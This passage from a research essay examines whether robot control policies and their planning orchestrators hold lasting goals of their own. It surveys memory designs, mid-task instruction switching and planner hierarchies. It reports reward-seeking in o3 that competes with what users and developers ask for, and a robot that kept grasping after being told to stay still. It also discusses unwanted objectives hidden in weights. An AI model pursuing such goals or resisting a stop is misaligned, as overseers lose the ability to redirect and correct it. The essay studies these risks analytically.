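where $z$ measures the trait, $w$ is success, bars mean averages, and $\text{Cov}$ is how strongly the two vary together. Suppose a robot lifts its arm high in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the others, and training copies only the successes. The covariance is 0.05 and average success is 0.5, so the share of attempts with a high lift rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This happens whether lifting the arm helps or merely coincides with something that does. In a language model learning school mathematics, the researchers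 found that a feature's initial correlation with reward went with the direction in which it changed.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a related framework for measuring these pressures and tested it on models in several reinforcement learning set-ups. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore a more specific hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The intuition is that if training is spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it can get reinforcement in all of them.

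Varied training made the CoinRun agents pursue the coin, and it seems to help robot policies follow instructions, but it may also favour policies that please the grader. That last effect is probably weak in robots for now. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned π∗0.6 separately for each task, so a trick that worked only for making espresso could earn the full reward on that task. This may change if robot training follows the path of language models, as Vedder expects in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, with imitation on a very large scale and then reinforcement learning in simulation.

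The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can produce a disposition that carries over across tasks and competes with what users and developers ask for, but they do not show that π∗0.6 has such a disposition. To be reward-seeking in this sense, a robot policy would have to represent the people who label its attempts and act on its estimate of what they reward. The words "Advantage: positive" in its prompt do not establish this, because the policy can use them as a cue for a certain style of movement. Its vision-language model may have learned from web text what a grader is, but nobody has shown that this knowledge affects the arm. Reward-seeking is more likely in the language model that plans a robot's longer tasks, since that model is much more like o3.

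Reward-seeking doesn't require a long horizon either. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it as a means, for instance to avoid modification. A robot that wants approval for its own sake might care only about the label for the current shirt, which leaves $N$ at 0, while one that wants it as a means could have a very large $N$. Their measure covers both, so the 87% figure is evidence of what the late version of o3 responds to, but not of how far ahead it looks.

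## What the policy carries over from one instruction to the next

Suppose a robot is halfway through "put the cup in the sink" when someone tells it to open a drawer instead. The new instruction replaces the old one in the prompt. If the robot still has the goal of getting the cup into the sink, something other than the prompt must be preserving it.

Asking the robot to move a cup doesn't change the policy's weights, so they hold no record of the request. The robot's physical state does change, because its hand is now above the counter, holding a cup. Some policies also store recent camera images, and some systems store text, such as a summary of the steps completed so far. *ChainVLA* (2026) describes a policy that feeds the movements it has predicted but not yet executed into its next computation, so a short part of its plan carries over too.

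Many policies keep no memory from one instruction to the next. The usual version of π0.5 computes each action chunk from the current images, the joint positions and the instruction. An earlier instruction can therefore affect later actions only through visible changes to the scene or the position of the arm.

### Wavering between two plans

A policy without a history can have trouble sticking to a plan even when the instruction stays the same. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot holding a slice of bread that has to go into a skillet at one stage of the task and back to the plate at another. The two moments look almost identical, and the instruction is the same at both.

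If $z$ stands for the plan, a policy that sees only the current image $o$ and the instruction $\ell$ in effect averages over the possible plans:

$$p(a \mid o, \ell) = \sum_z p(a \mid o, \ell, z)\; p(z \mid o, \ell)$$

If the skillet and the plate are equally likely and the policy samples a plan afresh for each of five chunks, the chance that all five follow the same plan is 1 in 16. Real policies are more consistent than this, because once the hand has moved towards the skillet, the skillet becomes more likely. If the policy also receives recent images, it can infer which stage it is in, and the probability of either the skillet or the plate gets close to 1.

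Lian and colleagues built AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated tasks with such look-alike moments. A policy that saw only the current image succeeded in 9.0% of trials. Adding the last four images barely helped (10.4%), but adding four images spread over the last 16 raised success to 28.1%, so how far back the images went mattered more than how many there were. IntentVLA, which runs recent images through a separate encoder, reached 45.8%. In a test on a real robot, IntentVLA put an average of 1.86 out of four snacks in a bag, compared with 1.20 for the policy without a history. It bagged all four in only 3 of 50 trials.

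For every chunk, the policy infers the "intent" in the name again from the images. That intent can last only as long as the images that reveal it stay in the window.

### How MEM stores the past

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, describe a memory system that covers longer periods. They added it to π0.6, and π0.7 uses part of it. It combines a memory of images with a memory in text:

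$$\pi_{\text{low}}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-K:t}, \hat{\ell}_{t+1}, \ell)\;\; \pi_{\text{high}}(\hat{\ell}_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t, \ell)$$

The high-level policy $\pi_{\text{high}}$ takes as input the request $\ell$, the current observation and a written summary $m_t$ of what has happened so far. It outputs the next subtask $\hat{\ell}_{t+1}$ and an updated summary. The low-level policy $\pi_{\text{low}}$ moves the arm. Its input includes the last $K$ observations but not the summary, so the summary affects the arm only through the choice of subtask.

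The image memory has to be fast, because a robot can't wait while its network processes a long video. An image encoder cuts each image into patches and compares them with one another. With $n$ patches per frame and $K$ frames, comparing every patch with every other across all frames takes about $n^2K^2$ comparisons. MEM compares patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the patch at the same position in earlier frames. This takes about $Kn^2 + nK^2$ comparisons. With 1,000 patches per frame and six frames, that is about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million.

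The encoder then discards the patches of all past frames and passes on only those of the current frame, which carry whatever information about the past the encoder has mixed into them. The rest of the network therefore receives the same number of tokens, or units of input, for six frames as for one.

In the main training, the image memory covered six frames one second apart. Torne and colleagues later extended it to 18 frames and 54 seconds. The text memory covers up to 15 minutes. They created its training examples by having a language model summarise recorded episodes and drop details that no longer mattered, such as the colours of bowls already in the cupboard. Listing all past subtasks worked much worse. Demonstrators rarely need to repeat a step, so a list with "pick up the bowl" four times in a row is unlike anything in the training data.

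Without memory, π0.6 found an object in one of four drawers 25% of the time, no better than chance. With MEM, it did so reliably. Image and text memory both helped with long jobs like cleaning a kitchen. Without the images, the robot could get stuck washing one plate, and without the text, it lost track of which doors it had opened. The images also helped it learn from failure within a task. For example, after missing a chopstick, it could try again at a different height.

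π0.7 takes up to six frames per camera, one second apart. Ai and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, it matched or beat specialised versions of π0.6 with MEM on four memory tasks, including scooping coffee and cleaning a window. They left out the history in 30% of training examples, as they did with parts of the prompt.

### A benchmark for robot memory

In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (October 2026) released 90 simulated tasks for testing what robot policies remember. In 80 of them, a cue the robot needs disappears from view. For example, the robot might see a coloured cube, lose sight of it and later have to pick out the matching one. The other ten keep the cue in view, as a control.

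The only policy they tested themselves was π0.5 without a history. After fine-tuning on 14 of the tasks, it averaged a 21.1% success rate. Seven of these tasks required a choice among a known number of equally likely candidates. A robot that handled objects perfectly but guessed which candidate to choose would succeed, on average, in about 35 of the 140 trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 33.

Cherepanov and colleagues point to a related project, μVLA, for a comparison with and without memory. It gave OpenVLA-OFT a small memory that the network updates as it runs. Average success rose from 42% to 84% on five tasks in its training data and from 7% to 23% on 18 others. The newer *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 74.0% success on five tasks from the benchmark's predecessor, almost 30 points above the best earlier VLA.

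In five of the 90 tasks, a brief cue partway through a longer job indicates something the robot should do once the job is finished. Cherepanov and colleagues call this holding a "pending intention". π0.5 scored 35% and 15% on the two such tasks it was tested on. But even a perfect score would not show that a policy can keep a goal after its instruction is gone, because the instruction covering both the job and the later action stays in the prompt and the policy only has to remember what the cue was.

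### When a goal counts as persistent

A robot can store the fact that a cup is on the counter without being committed to moving it, just as someone can remember which page of a novel they reached without intending to finish it.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal. An agent has a persistent goal if both of these hold:

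- It has the goal that something will become true, and believes that it isn't true yet.
- It will not drop the goal before it believes either that the goal has been achieved or that it never can be.

This definition doesn't depend on where the goal comes from, so a goal from an instruction could qualify. But the second condition is very demanding. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), call an agent that meets it fanatically committed. They contrast this with relativized commitment, where the agent can also drop a goal when the reason for it lapses. For example, a good waiter stops clearing a cup when the customer says "I'm still drinking that", even though the waiter could still clear it.

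An instruction that stays in the prompt can make a policy look committed, as with the cup that someone slid along the table. In *PRTS* (2026), people disturbed robots mid-task, for instance by moving a gear back after the robot had assembled it. The paper's own policy redid the affected steps, whereas π0 largely continued its usual sequence. There were only about five such trials per task, and they can't show what a policy would carry over to a new instruction.

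### The interrupted cup

The definition can be applied to the cup one step at a time, using "believes" loosely for whatever the system registers about the world.

1. The instruction is "put the cup in the sink", and the cup is on the counter. The robot picks it up. The first condition is met if the robot has the goal at all.
2. Someone says "open the drawer". The cup is not in the sink, but it could still get there. Neither ground for dropping the goal applies, so if the goal was persistent, the robot still has it.
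3. The robot sets the cup down and opens the drawer. It would do this whether it had dropped the goal or only postponed it.
4. The drawer is open, and nobody says anything further. A robot with the persistent goal goes back for the cup.

Going back to the cup would not prove persistence, because the robot might put cups in sinks by default when it sees them, even if nobody had mentioned the cup. One would have to run that case too and compare the results.

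The robot's behaviour at step 4 depends on its design. *SwitchVLA* (2025) describes a policy built for such interruptions. It receives both the previous and current instructions, and either carries on, reverses its recent movements or moves towards the new task. After each chunk, the current instruction overwrites the previous one, so the policy retains the request about the cup for only a single chunk.

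| What the system has | What is left of the cup request | Likely behaviour once the drawer is open |
|---|---|---|
| Current images only | A cup standing on the counter | Treats it like any other cup |
| A few seconds of images, as in π0.7 | Images of the reach, until they leave the window | The same, if the drawer took longer than that |
| The previous instruction, as in SwitchVLA | The old instruction, for one chunk | The same |
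| A wider task still in the prompt, such as "tidy the kitchen" | The wider task | May go back, because the cup is part of the job |
| A written summary, as in MEM | Perhaps a note that the cup is on the counter | Goes back if the high-level policy treats the note as unfinished work |

Systems designed to resume interrupted work usually rely on something outside the policy to do so. In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a navigation benchmark of about 80,000 episodes in which an urgent task interrupts a sequence of others. After the urgent task, the agent receives the instruction for the next unfinished task again. In *CIRRA* (2026), a higher-level system pauses a policy and later restarts it from the current camera images. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) also recommends keeping the record of progress in the software around the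 models.

### Changing the instruction in mid-task

A robot may never carry out a new instruction that arrives partway through a task. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had π0 and π0.5 fetch one of two identical bowls in simulation, then asked for the other. The policies followed the new instruction in all 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later, although the gripper would not close on the bowl for another 20 to 40 steps. In later switches, π0.5 completed the old task 72% of the time and mostly froze in the remaining trials.

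Li and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations, each of which has a single instruction throughout. At the start, the network needs the instruction to know which bowl to fetch. Once the arm is heading for one bowl, the images already reveal the task, and the instruction is as redundant as in the CAST example of the chest of drawers. Li and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores the instruction in such states gets the same training score as one that would follow a new instruction, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot change this.

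Their other results fit the explanation. When the new instruction changed only the object's destination, π0.5 followed it in all 48 trials up to step 40, because an arm reaching for a bowl does not yet show where the bowl will go. They also measured how far a new instruction turned the movement towards the new bowl, as a fraction of the turn needed. For π0.5, this fraction fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.01 at step 20, while the network's attention to the words stayed above 90% of its initial level.

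Li and colleagues could stop π0.5 from fetching the old bowl despite a new instruction by moving the robot's arm. When a script returned the arm to its starting position, the policy carried out the new instruction in 90% of trials and never completed the old task. When they moved the arm close to the new bowl instead, it succeeded in 93%. Fetching the old bowl against instructions seems to fit the definition of a persistent goal, but a robot with that goal would have gone back for the bowl from either place. The arm's position had kept the policy on the old task.

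*DeRail* (2026) supports this with tests of five policies, including two world-action models. At each switch, the researchers discarded queued movements and cleared any stored context, so only the scene and the robot's posture could still reflect the old task. The policies still did worse the later the switch came. With a switch at step 25, success on one benchmark ranged from 12% to 59%. Sometimes the robot drifted towards a task that was neither the old one nor the new one, which is hard to explain as continued pursuit of the old instruction.

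The researchers also fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. When the gripper was already close to an object, the robot often went on to grasp it. The robot was probably responding to the familiar sight of a gripper next to an object, though its behavior could easily be mistaken for resistance to being stopped. Either way, people need a way to stop the robot that doesn't go through the policy.

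Training can largely fix the problem. Li and colleagues generated 589 episodes that included switches and trained π0.5 on them. Ordinary imitation learning on this data raised success on mid-task switches from about 1% to 85%, and a version that routed the instruction through a special token reached 92%.

### Whether longer memory creates lasting objectives

To some extent, longer memory brings policies closer to lasting objectives. A goal can outlast the instruction it came from only if something stores it. A written summary stores it more reliably than the scene does, because anyone can move the objects in the scene. MEM's high-level policy writes its own summary and reads it again at the next step. If the summary included "the cup still has to go in the sink", the policy could keep producing subtasks for that goal after the person had cancelled the request.

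But the length of a robot's memory only limits how long it could keep a goal. Torne and colleagues hope to extend memory from a single episode to weeks, months or years. A robot with such a memory could know where every cup in the house belongs and still not put any away until someone asks. Those facts would make it better at any job it received, but they wouldn't give it a reason to prefer one job to another.

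The more realistic worry is that a memory that stops a robot from wavering between the skillet and the plate might also make it harder to redirect. The argument about the bowls should apply to memory as well. When the request stays fixed throughout a recorded episode, the history also reveals what the request was, so training on such episodes cannot distinguish a system that takes its goal from the current request from one that takes it from memory. With a written summary, the effect could last for minutes after the arm had moved away. Training on episodes in which the request changes should help, as it did with the bowls. Engineers could also erase the memory at every new request, but then the robot would lose its record of which doors it had left open.

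## The orchestrator that chooses the steps

A robot that goes back to a cup after an interruption usually does so because an orchestrator still has the original request and repeats the instruction. A goal that covers a whole task, such as a packed suitcase, is therefore more likely to be in the orchestrator than in the policy.

### Packing a suitcase for London

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a system with two models. The orchestrator is Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the embodied reasoning model. The policy is a VLA that shares the name Gemini Robotics 1.5, and the orchestrator calls it as a tool, much as it would call a web search. The main example is a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London:

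1. The orchestrator receives the request. With the user's permission, it looks up the itinerary and a weather forecast to choose suitable clothes.
2. It writes a plan consisting of instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. It sends an instruction to the VLA. The VLA divides this into pieces that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may divide those into single motions, like closing the gripper.
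4. The orchestrator judges from the robot's observations whether the instruction has succeeded.
5. It sends the next instruction, or changes the plan if something has gone wrong.

London matters only in the first two steps. It is the reason for packing a rain jacket, but the VLA receives an instruction about a jacket and a suitcase, and it could produce the same movements if the trip were to Bergen. The two jobs are even more clearly separate in one of the test tasks, where a person says they are vegetarian and allergic to nuts and asks the robot to put all the food they can't eat into a basket. The orchestrator has to work out, with the help of a web search, that this means the sardines and the granola, but the policy can do its part without any information about the allergy.

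The DeepMind team ran eight tasks of this kind on two types of two-armed robot and scored how much of each task the robot completed. The VLA on its own, writing out its own steps, scored 44% at most. With ER 1.5 as the orchestrator, the system often scored close to 80%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator, it scored only a little over half as much as with ER 1.5 on the more complex tasks.

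| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Both systems used the same VLA, so changing the orchestrator alone halved the failures. Better planning accounts for 16.5 points of the 22.5-point drop in the failure rate. The VLA's own failures also became rarer, perhaps because ER 1.5 gave it instructions that were easier to follow.

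### Gemini Robotics ER 2

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can give the newer ER 2 a VLA, navigation software or any other function as a tool, and that ER 2 works out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's only output, so ER 2 can move things only by sending text to a system that controls a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

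To test how well the model judges progress, Hansen and Xu had it sort video frames into five levels, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did better than the other models in the comparison. It was much better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

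Misjudging progress affects how long a goal lasts. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent may drop a persistent goal once it believes the goal has been achieved. An orchestrator that classifies a half-tied rubbish bag as tied will drop that step too early, even if it still has the overall request.

DeepMind also tested how well ER 2 directs different kinds of helper. In one set of tests, it gave instructions to a VLA on a real robot, in another to a VLA in simulation, and in a third to a person who steered the robot by remote control. A blog post by the software company eesel lists Google DeepMind's scores:

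| What carries out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A person at the remote controls | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

The blog post suggests that the person recovers from bad grasps and fills in what the instructions leave out, which seems likely. Even with a person in control, the system missed about a quarter of the possible score, and much of that shortfall is presumably due to the orchestrator.

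Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed the work once the area was clear. The request could stay in the orchestrator's context while the robot stood still, so the stop interrupted the movement without cancelling the task. A written memory like MEM's can also preserve a request during a pause, and *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) proposes another design of this kind. To cancel a task in such a system, someone has to change the text the orchestrator works from.

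### How much long tasks depend on the planner

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared robots with and without an orchestrator. They write the combined system as

$$\pi(a \mid h_t, I) = \int \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t, l)\; \pi_{\text{VLM}}(l \mid h_t, I)\; dl$$

Here $I$ is the person's request, $l$ an instruction to the VLA, $o_t$ the current observation, $h_t$ the planner's record of observations so far, and $a$ the robot's action. The integral averages over all the instructions the planner might give. As in π0.5, the request appears only in the planner's factor. The instruction stays the same until a trigger, such as a timer or a success detector, returns control to the planner.

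In a "flat" system, the request goes straight to the VLA. Hu and colleagues compared this with a simple hierarchy and with one that combined the best options from their earlier tests. All three systems used the same VLA. In simulation, they tested five examples of each type of task, with 200 trials per example and two minutes per trial. They also had a real robot put fruit on plates of the matching colour.

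| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect requests | Fruit placed correctly by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat VLA | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

Four of the five long tasks had only two steps, such as putting a banana in a bowl and a mug on a plate, and the fifth had three. If each step succeeded as often as a short task and the steps were independent, the flat VLA would have completed about 46% of the long tasks. It completed only 25.3%, so the accumulation of ordinary errors doesn't fully explain its failures. The simple hierarchy came fairly close to 46%, so the planner may have helped mainly by turning each long task back into separate short ones.

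In simulation, the best hierarchy was helped by data the simulator supplied on which objects were touching. The version on the real robot worked without that data and still did four times as well as the flat VLA, though in only five trials with three pieces of fruit each. Hu and colleagues found the same ranking with a different planner, VLA and benchmark: 43.3% for the flat system, 70.0% for the simple hierarchy and 83.8% for the best one.

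Using a larger planner did not improve results. When both models could reason before answering, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 58.2% on long tasks and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.1%. Without reasoning, Flash-Lite's score fell to 48.7%. The system tolerated a success detector that was wrong 10% of the time, but more frequent false reports of success greatly reduced its performance because the planner moved on from unfinished steps.

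The planner also depends on a policy that follows instructions. When the researchers further trained a small VLA on demonstrations from the simulation, its success rate on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%, which they attributed to worse instruction following. When they fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, the system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. An orchestrator can have the right goal and choose the right steps but still fail because the policy does what it usually does in that scene.

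Hu and colleagues say that a perfect VLA would make the planner almost pointless, since it could carry out any request directly. They think it more realistic that future VLAs will do short tasks very reliably but still need help with long ones. To imitate this, they used a scripted controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly. With the full planning system, it completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks, but removing parts of that system could reduce this to nearly zero. The orchestrator and policy may stay separate for some time for practical reasons, but nothing about goals requires the split.

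### Choosing how much detail to give

An orchestrator's plan helps only if it can be expressed in commands the policy responds to. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained policies to follow commands at several levels of detail, including whole tasks, subtasks, motions ("move left"), positions in the camera image, and paths for the gripper. They used other models to generate almost two million commands from a dataset of about 38,000 task labels.

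In the first test, a person took the orchestrator's place. The person could change the command at any time but had to wait at least two seconds between changes, to avoid steering the robot by remote control. The robot completed nearly all the tasks when the person could use every type of command, but did much worse when the person could use only whole-task commands. The policy evidently had the necessary skills but needed well-chosen commands to use them.

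Gemini 3.0 could use some of this flexibility when it replaced the person. In one trial, the robot kept reaching for a toy vegetable instead of the hammer it was supposed to pick up. A planner limited to subtasks can detect this mistake but can only repeat "reach for the hammer", which may fail again. With the wider range of commands, the planner directed the robot to move right and up to the hammer's handle.

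More detailed commands reduce the policy's executive autonomy, its freedom to choose the means. With "pack the rain jacket", the policy chooses the route, the grasp and the order of movements. It has much less to choose with "move right and up", but it still has some freedom. Chen and colleagues found that the policy used the scene to interpret even "move left", moving left towards an object instead of simply going left.

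### Putting a person in either position

In these systems, a person can do the orchestrator's job or the policy's job. Replacing one part and checking whether the robot still pursues the task could therefore show where the task-level goal is.

Ai and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a person. They wanted π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task missing from their robot data. Requesting the whole task did not work, since it has several stages and can take five minutes. But the same policy could do it when a person chose the steps and gave instructions like "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

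The ER 2 tests did the reverse. A person replaced the policy, the orchestrator continued to choose the steps, and the score went up.

The coaching and remote-control tests each show that a person can replace one component, the orchestrator in the first and the policy in the second, but the two replacements need different information. The coach has to know that the potato should end up in the air fryer to give instructions that complete the task. The person at the controls needs only the current instruction, and can pick up a potato without being told what it is for. This is good evidence that the task-level goal is needed to choose the steps but not to carry them out.

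The test is weaker evidence about whether the policy has goals of its own. The person at the controls probably had many goals, and they didn't affect the test. A policy with its own objective could pass just as easily, as long as that objective didn't interfere with picking up potatoes.

A policy that needs coaching may still have the goal. A learner driver may want to get to the station and still need the instructor to say when to change gear. When π0.7 failed at the air fryer task without coaching, it may have had the goal but lacked the knowledge to achieve it.

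A sharper test would give the two parts conflicting goals. One could enter "load the air fryer" as the overall task in π0.7's prompt and then coach the robot through emptying it. If the robot followed the coaching as well as it does when the coaching matches the overall task, the overall task would have little effect on what the arm does. If it kept putting the potato back, the policy would be pursuing more than the current step. Even then, that behavior could come from the words in the prompt, and one would have to remove them to see whether the weights held anything similar.

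### What "outside" means when one network does both jobs

A robot's goals are easiest to picture as coming from outside when one model sends orders to a separate one, but many systems are not built this way.

| System | What writes the subtask | Does the overall request reach the part that moves the arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 with ER 1.5 | A separate model | Only as far as the orchestrator's instructions mention it |
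| π0.5 | The same network, in an earlier step | No |
| π0.7 | A person, or a high-level policy with the same architecture | Yes, if it is in the prompt |
| Thinking VLA | The VLA itself, as text | Yes, alongside its own text |

The Thinking VLA is Gemini Robotics 1.5 in a mode where it writes down its next step before acting. This text is added to the model's context with the instruction and helps determine the movement. In one run, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a white bag. Once it had grasped a tennis ball, the written step changed from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag, although no separate model had confirmed the grasp. When a water bottle slipped from the right hand and landed near the left, the next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

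These steps come from inside the policy by any ordinary standard, but each lasts a few seconds and serves whatever request the robot has received. A goal that a network generates can therefore still change with the instruction, and such a goal is not an internally held objective in the sense that matters for power-seeking.

Ai and colleagues also used the instructions from coaching sessions to fine-tune π0.7 as a high-level policy, without recording any new movements. This policy takes the request, the robot's observations and the instructions so far, and writes the next instruction. On five tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a rice cooker, the robot then did about as well on its own as it had with a live coach.

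The robot now has the knowledge to load an air fryer, but not necessarily the goal, because its high-level policy still takes the request as an input. However, coaching could also give that policy a default of its own, triggered by the scene, so that it proposes loading the air fryer whenever there is one next to a potato. A simple test would be to ask the robot to put the potato in the fridge instead.

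### The whole system as the agent

Perhaps the goal belongs to the whole system rather than to one part of it. Packing a suitcase for London requires both the orchestrator, to work out that London will be wet, and the policy, to lift the jacket. Similarly, when a person packs, we say that the person wants to go to London, without attributing that desire to a region of their brain.

Dennett's test supports treating the orchestrator and the policy as one agent. Suppose the forecast changes from rain to sunshine. Someone who assumes that the whole system is trying to pack for London would expect it to leave the jacket in the wardrobe and pack sunglasses. Nobody could predict this from the policy alone, which would pack either item if told to. The only goal that helps predict what the policy does is the goal of the current step.

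The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations such as companies and courts can be agents. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and the ability to act on the motivations in light of the representations. Their introductory example is a small robot that moves around a tabletop and sets fallen cylinders upright. The suitcase system meets these conditions at least as well as that robot does. The forecast and camera images serve as representations, and the plan serves as a motivation.

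But List and Pettit also argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, and this part of their argument fits the robot less well. For example, a family voting on whether to pack a rain jacket might agree to pack it if it is going to rain and there is room in the suitcase.

| | Will it rain? | Is there room? | Pack the jacket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Father | Yes | No | No |
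| Daughter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority believes that it will rain and that there is room, but votes against packing the jacket. To be consistent, the family has to overrule the majority on at least one of these questions. If it goes by the votes on rain and room, it will pack a jacket that most of its members would leave at home. The decision then belongs to the family in a way that it doesn't belong to the parents and daughter separately.

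Nothing like this happens between the orchestrator and the policy, because the policy has no vote on the jacket. The system's plan is the orchestrator's plan, as in a family where one parent decides everything. The pair can still count as an agent, but its task-level goal is nothing more than the orchestrator's. ER 2 can make different types of robot work together, however, and if each had its own orchestrator and they settled plans by voting, the team could adopt a plan that most of them had rejected.

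Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer another reason to draw the boundary widely. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts what is written in it, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

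The written summary in MEM matches the notebook well. The high-level policy wrote the summary, has it at every step and relies on it without checking. The summary would be part of the robot's memory even if it were on a server in another building. The orchestrator's instructions are a poorer match from the policy's side, because the policy always has the current instruction and relies on it but never wrote or accepted it.

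Otto would also still want to see the exhibition if he lost his notebook, whereas a policy that loses its instruction may have nothing to pursue except the usual task in that scene. Clark and Chalmers suggest in passing that a waiter who knows what a diner likes to eat might hold part of the diner's desires. The orchestrator could hold the robot's desires in the same way, but unlike the diner, the robot may have no desires apart from the ones held for it.

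### The orchestrator also takes orders

Treating the whole system as the agent raises the original question again, because the system's goal comes from a user. If the policy has no goal of its own because the orchestrator supplied it, then by the same reasoning the orchestrator has none because the user supplied it. The user may in turn be going to London only because an employer said so. As with the waiter and the collie, where a goal came from does not settle whose it is. But finding the task-level goal in the orchestrator does not show that the orchestrator would have that goal without the request.

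Still, the orchestrator is more likely to have such an aim. It works on a request for minutes, while the policy may follow an instruction for only a few seconds. It also chooses subgoals that nobody mentioned, like the rain jacket. ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so findings about the goals of language models apply to it more directly than to the network that moves the arm.

An orchestrator with a lasting aim would not need a policy that shared it, which matters for the argument about short horizons. "Fetch the spare battery" is an ordinary instruction, and a policy would carry it out whether the battery was for finishing today's dishes or for adding to a reserve. The system could therefore be preparing for next month even if the policy's horizon were half a second.

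Some orchestrators already do more than pass on requests. Parada describes a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain. In such cases, the goal the system pursues can differ from the one the user supplied. If the difference comes from a line in the prompt, such as an instruction to keep away from people, that line is just another externally supplied goal. But if training has put the objective in the weights, the system holds it internally, though it is still an objective that the developers want.

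Training could store an unwanted objective in the same place. It might be harder to notice in an orchestrator than in a policy, because there are many sensible ways to pack a suitcase, and a preference for one of them can look like good judgement.

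## Tests for objectives held inside the policy

A robot that closes the fridge when told to gives no evidence of having an objective about fridges. But suppose it also closes the fridge when told only to wipe the counter or fold a shirt. The policy may be copying the people who recorded its training data, if they kept closing fridges, or it may hold an objective that its instructions never mention.

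### What has to be shown

The claim that a policy has an internally held objective has four parts, and each rules out a simpler explanation:

- The policy brings about one outcome under different instructions. The fridge ends up closed whether the robot is wiping, folding or fetching, so the goal does not come from the current instruction.
- It uses varied means. The robot pushes the door with its elbow when its hand is full, and moves a bottle that keeps the door from closing. A fixed response to the sight of an open fridge would not do this.
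- The behaviour outlasts any instruction that could have caused it. The robot still closes fridges after engineers have taken every mention of them out of the prompt and the orchestrator's notes. Otherwise a leftover request could pass for a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense.
- Something in the weights or memory produces the behaviour. Changing it changes what the robot does about fridges and leaves its other skills mostly intact.

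If the behaviour stops when engineers erase the robot's memory, the objective was stored there; if it continues, the objective is more likely in the weights. A policy could meet all four conditions and still be harmless, because an objective such as closing fridges hurts nobody and the power-seeking argument also assumes a long horizon.

A robot's behaviour can be misleading evidence of its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have a goal but fail because it lacks the skill, and that an agent with unwanted goals may behave well when that serves them. The second possibility is remote for today's robot policies, but the first is common. For example, a robot may leave the fridge open because it can't close doors reliably.

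### Scoring a goal on two objects

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's test into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. One proposes a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. Then one imagines a system that pursues $U$ with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better this imaginary system predicts the real one's choices than blind guessing does. For a single choice,

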